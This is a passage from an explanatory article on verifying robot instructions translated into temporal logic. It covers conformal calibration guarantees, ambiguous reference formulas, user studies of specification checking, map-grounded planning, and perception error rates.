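The program sets the threshold by conformal prediction, much as KnowNo does. It scores each of 200 instructions with known formulas by the lowest share that either model gave to a correct symbol at any step. For new instructions from the same source, the finished formula is then guaranteed to be equivalent to the correct one with at least the chosen probability. This guarantee holds on average, and only if users always pick the right symbol when asked.

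| Target | Correct formulas | Formulas that needed the user | Correct without DeepSeek | Needed the user without DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 95.3% | 30% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 97.0% | 36% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 98.2% | 36.5% |

With the second model, the user has to answer many fewer questions. By comparison, taking GPT-4o's most frequent answer at every step, without calibration or help, gave the right formula for 87.4% of 182 instructions. The tests are small, with ten rounds of 20 instructions for each target. Even two errors in 200 independent translations would only show, at 95% confidence, that at least about 97% of translations are correct, so support for the 99% figure comes mainly from the calibration.

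Most of the errors were misplaced brackets, which can change the task completely. For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", GPT-4o wrote

F (monument ∧ photo) ∧ G monument

This formula requires the robot to be at the monument from the start. The correct formula, F (monument ∧ photo ∧ G monument), requires it to stay there only after it arrives.

The guarantee doesn't cover unfamiliar kinds of instruction. Sundarsingh and colleagues calibrated the system on delivery tasks and tested it on other kinds, such as relaying messages and answering questions. With a 95% target, only 79.5% of the formulas were correct, yet the system asked the user for help with only 3.5% of them.

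### Withholding doubtful formulas

ConformalNL2LTL controls how a formula is built. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, August 2026) instead takes a finished formula from any translator and either passes it to the planner or withholds it.

The system checks the formula in two ways. First, one language model translates the formula back into English, and another scores how well the result matches the original instruction. Second, the system translates the instruction into a formula five times and measures how many of the formulas are equivalent. It combines the results into a suspicion score and withholds the formula if the score is above a threshold.

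In one example, the instruction called for two objects to overlap for ten consecutive time units, starting between times 12 and 17. The formula instead required them to overlap from 20 to 30 time units after that start. The English version of the formula contained "between 20 and 30", the second model detected the mismatch, and the system withheld the formula.

The threshold comes from n past translations that someone has marked right or wrong. The program picks the most lenient threshold for which

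(wrong formulas accepted + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 200 past translations and α at 10%, the system can accept at most 19 wrong formulas. For a new instruction from the same source, the chance that it accepts a wrong formula is guaranteed to be at most α.

This chance is a share of all instructions, including those whose formulas the system withholds, so the error rate among accepted formulas can be much higher. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on signal temporal logic (STL), which adds time limits and measured quantities to LTL, and it mistranslated 48% of the instructions. With α at 10%, the system accepted 34.7% of the formulas. The guarantee allows ten wrong formulas per 100 instructions, so up to 29% of the accepted ones could be wrong. An owner could misread "10% risk" as meaning that nine in ten accepted formulas are right.

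The method still accepted wrong formulas much less often than an ordinary conformal threshold on the same scores. Across three levels of difficulty, it did so for 6.9% to 9.7% of instructions, compared with 32.6% to 37.3% for the ordinary threshold.

The system also works better with a better translator. A model trained to translate into a formal language for spatial relations mistranslated 30.9% of the hardest instructions. By withholding about 23% of the formulas, the system reduced the wrong formulas it accepted to 8.8% of instructions, or about 11% of accepted formulas. With GPT-5.2 translating into LTL, at least half of the translations were wrong, and the system could meet the 10% limit across all difficulty levels only by withholding every formula.

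Agreement between repeated translations was weak evidence of correctness. When GPT-5.2 translated an STL instruction consistently, the formula was still wrong 37.5% of the time. Translating the formula back into English catches some of these errors.

A further filter withholds instructions unlike those used in calibration. It reduced accepted errors from 12.3% to 7.6% of instructions when a threshold calibrated on medium-difficulty STL instructions was applied to the hardest ones. When a threshold calibrated on the hardest instructions was applied to medium ones, the rate stayed at 15.1%.

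### Who decides which formula is correct

Both systems count a translation as correct if it is equivalent to a reference formula that someone has judged correct. Their guarantees therefore cover agreement with that person's reading of the instruction.

One of Sundarsingh and colleagues' instructions tells the robot to stay out of region 5 until it reaches street 4 "while delivering" a pass from a house to an office. This could mean that the robot may start the delivery before it reaches street 4, or that it must reach the street first. The team used the first reading as the reference and counted the second as an error. They acknowledge that the guarantee may fail if the robot's user reads such sentences differently from the person who supplied the calibration formulas.

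Wang and colleagues found 114 instructions in their benchmark that are each paired with conflicting reference formulas. No check based only on the instruction and its translation can determine which formula applies.

If the person who calibrates the system and the robot's owner disagree about what 5% of instructions mean, a 95% guarantee falls to 90% in the worst case. Researchers seldom measure this disagreement. In *CEDAR* (2026), which learns formal task descriptions for agents in simulated worlds such as Minecraft, one author supplied all the human feedback on the specifications. The paper notes that the system can learn the wrong task from a single wrong example.

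*Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) presents a translator that returns a scored set of candidate formulas instead of choosing one. The set could include both readings of the fridge clause, and somebody would then have to ask the owner which one they meant.

### Whether owners can check a formula

The case for proofs depends on people being able to spot a wrong formula. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of how people misunderstand LTL, warns that software will apply a property even when its user has misunderstood it.

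Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this in *STL* with 62 people, some of whom knew formal methods. For each of 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid, participants had to say whether every plan that satisfied a given specification would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it. They were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing.

Participants tended to approve specifications, including bad ones. When a specification allowed a loss, they misjudged it more often than not. Writing specifications in English instead of symbols made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

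This seriously weakens the claim that a written formula makes errors easy to catch. But the game was new to the participants, and Siu and colleagues don't claim that the figures apply directly to real robots. The question was also hard, because it covered every plan the specification allowed. In data from *Little Tricky Logic*, people with some training did better at judging whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula.

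Owners may therefore find it easier to judge examples. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a system that shows the user sequences of events and asks whether each is acceptable. Each answer eliminates the formulas inconsistent with it. For the soup, the robot could ask, "May I heat the soup before I shut the fridge?" A "no" eliminates the lenient formula, and the owner never has to read any logic. If each question split the remaining candidates in half, 20 answers would be enough to pick one formula out of a million.

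Asking the owner to write out the steps is less reliable, because people tend to include steps they don't care about. Li and Porfirio (2026), in *Distill*, give the example of a nurse who tells a robot to fetch medication, go to room 1201 and hand it to the patient. If the robot met the patient in the hallway, it would still have to go to the room before handing over the medication. Their interface removes steps that later ones imply, then asks whether the user cares about each remaining action or only its result, and whether the order matters.

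### A formula grounded in a map

The right formula doesn't help if the robot misidentifies the objects in it. *Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models*, by Quartey, Rosen and colleagues, presents LIMP, a system that connects each formula to a map of the robot's surroundings.

The robot explores the space and builds a 3D map. GPT-4 translates the instruction into an LTL formula, with a precise description of each object, such as "the yellow cabinet above the fridge that is next to the stove". Vision models then find every cabinet, fridge and stove in the robot's images and place them on the map. The program discards the cabinets that don't fit the description, converts the formula into an automaton and plans a route that satisfies it.

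LIMP shows the user the objects and the order of steps in English. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) says the user can approve the formula or type a correction, which the program sends back to the language model for another attempt. The reported results don't include this step, so they don't show whether users would catch mistakes.

Quartey and colleagues tested LIMP on 150 instructions in five real environments. On the 39 that combined descriptions of objects with rules about order, LIMP produced a correct plan 79% of the time, compared with 38% for two planners that don't use logic. It did worse than one of those planners on indirect requests, such as one from a user who says they like fruit and asks the robot to put something they would enjoy on the yellow sofa.

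LIMP builds its plans to satisfy the formula, so in a sense every plan was proven correct, but about a fifth of the plans for those 39 instructions were still wrong. The order of steps was right for 92% of them, so most of the failures had other causes, such as choosing the wrong object or passing too close to one the robot had to avoid. LIMP's separate stages help show where these errors arose.

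The team identifies misclassified objects as the main source of error in LIMP's mapping stage. Users can inspect the map but can't correct it interactively. LIMP also assumes that nothing changes after the robot makes the map, so it would miss a fridge that someone opened later. It interprets directions such as "left of" from the map's starting point, which may not be where the speaker is standing.

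### A 2% error, repeated

A condition such as "the fridge is shut" also needs checking while the robot works. The automaton treats it as a fact, but it comes from a learned image classifier that may be wrong.

Suppose the classifier is wrong 2% of the time, and the robot checks the door once a second while the soup heats for a minute. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 70%

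Under the strict formula, a single false "open" reading during heating moves the automaton to "failed". If the 2% error rate applies when the door is shut, a robot that did everything right would appear to fail in about 70% of tasks.

Independent errors are easy to reduce. If the robot takes five readings and goes with the majority, the error rate drops from 2% to about 0.008%, because at least three of the five readings would have to be wrong.

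But readings one second apart come from the same camera in the same light. In the extreme case, the classifier is always wrong in 2% of kitchens, perhaps because of a glass door, and always right in the rest. The chance of an error during a task is then 2% instead of 70%, but taking a majority no longer helps because all five readings are wrong together. Real classifiers are probably somewhere in between, so the error rate per image doesn't determine the error rate per task. Testers have to measure the error rate per task directly, over whole tasks in many kitchens.

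The direction of the error matters too, because a false "open" may only make the robot stop and look again, while a false "shut" can leave the fridge open all night. The 2% figure may also be optimistic, since Gemini Robotics ER 2 failed to recognize 46% of finished steps from still images in the LADDER tests.

### Success rules in whole-task tests

Testing whole tasks, which critics of proofs usually prefer, still requires someone to decide what counts as success. Automated tests use a written rule, which can fail to match what the user wanted, just as a formula can.

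In *SPECOLA*, Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026) argue that success rates in simulated benchmarks hide a lot about how the robot performed. The rate can depend on an arbitrary threshold, such as how close an object must be to its target. A robot may pass even though it collided hard with something on the way, or because the test ended just before the object fell over.

Their tool scores each run against STL rules. The score is positive if the robot obeyed the rule and negative if it didn't, and the size of the score shows the margin. If the rule is that a door must never be more than 2 centimetres open, the score is 2 minus the widest gap, so a gap of 1.5 centimetres scores 0.5 and a gap of 5 scores −3. For a task in which the robot puts a bowl in a drawer and closes it, they also check that no contact force on the robot reaches 140 newtons.

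This reveals near misses and rough handling, but somebody still had to choose the 140-newton value. The tool also reads exact positions and forces from the simulator, whereas a robot in a home has to estimate them.

One advantage of whole-task testing is that a person watching the robot can object to things nobody thought to write down, such as a hot bowl set down on a child's homework. Test results reflect these objections only if that person knows what the owner wanted and is allowed to fail a run for reasons outside the rules.

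### Studies that would settle it

The most useful study would compare the formulas people accept with the behaviour they want. Participants would give instructions for their own kitchens, and a system would translate the instructions into formulas. Some participants would see the formula in English, and others would answer questions about example plans. Researchers would deliberately include some wrong formulas, because when most formulas are right, people who approve everything look like good checkers.

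Each participant would then watch several different runs that satisfy the formula they accepted, including the strangest ones it allows, and say whether each was what they meant. If 59 randomly chosen participants each accepted one formula and none objected to any run, researchers could claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of accepted formulas pass this test.

The results would show how much checking helps. At GPT-4o's uncalibrated accuracy of 87.4%, if people approved all the right formulas and caught half the wrong ones, 6.7% of the formulas they accepted would still be wrong. If they caught nine in ten, that would fall to 1.4%. If people catch few errors with either method, the critics are right that a written formula offers little protection.

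In a separate study of perception, researchers would record the outputs of the robot's classifiers during complete tasks in many homes, have people label the same images, and count the tasks with at least one error that matters. This count would include the effect of correlated errors without assuming that errors are independent.

A certifier could then include both results in the certificate as tested assumptions of the proof. If the formula matches the owner's meaning in 95% of tasks and the robot's readings are good enough in 95%, both may hold in as few as 90%. With a proof of 95% success, the certifier could then promise that the robot does what the owner meant at least 85.5% of the time.
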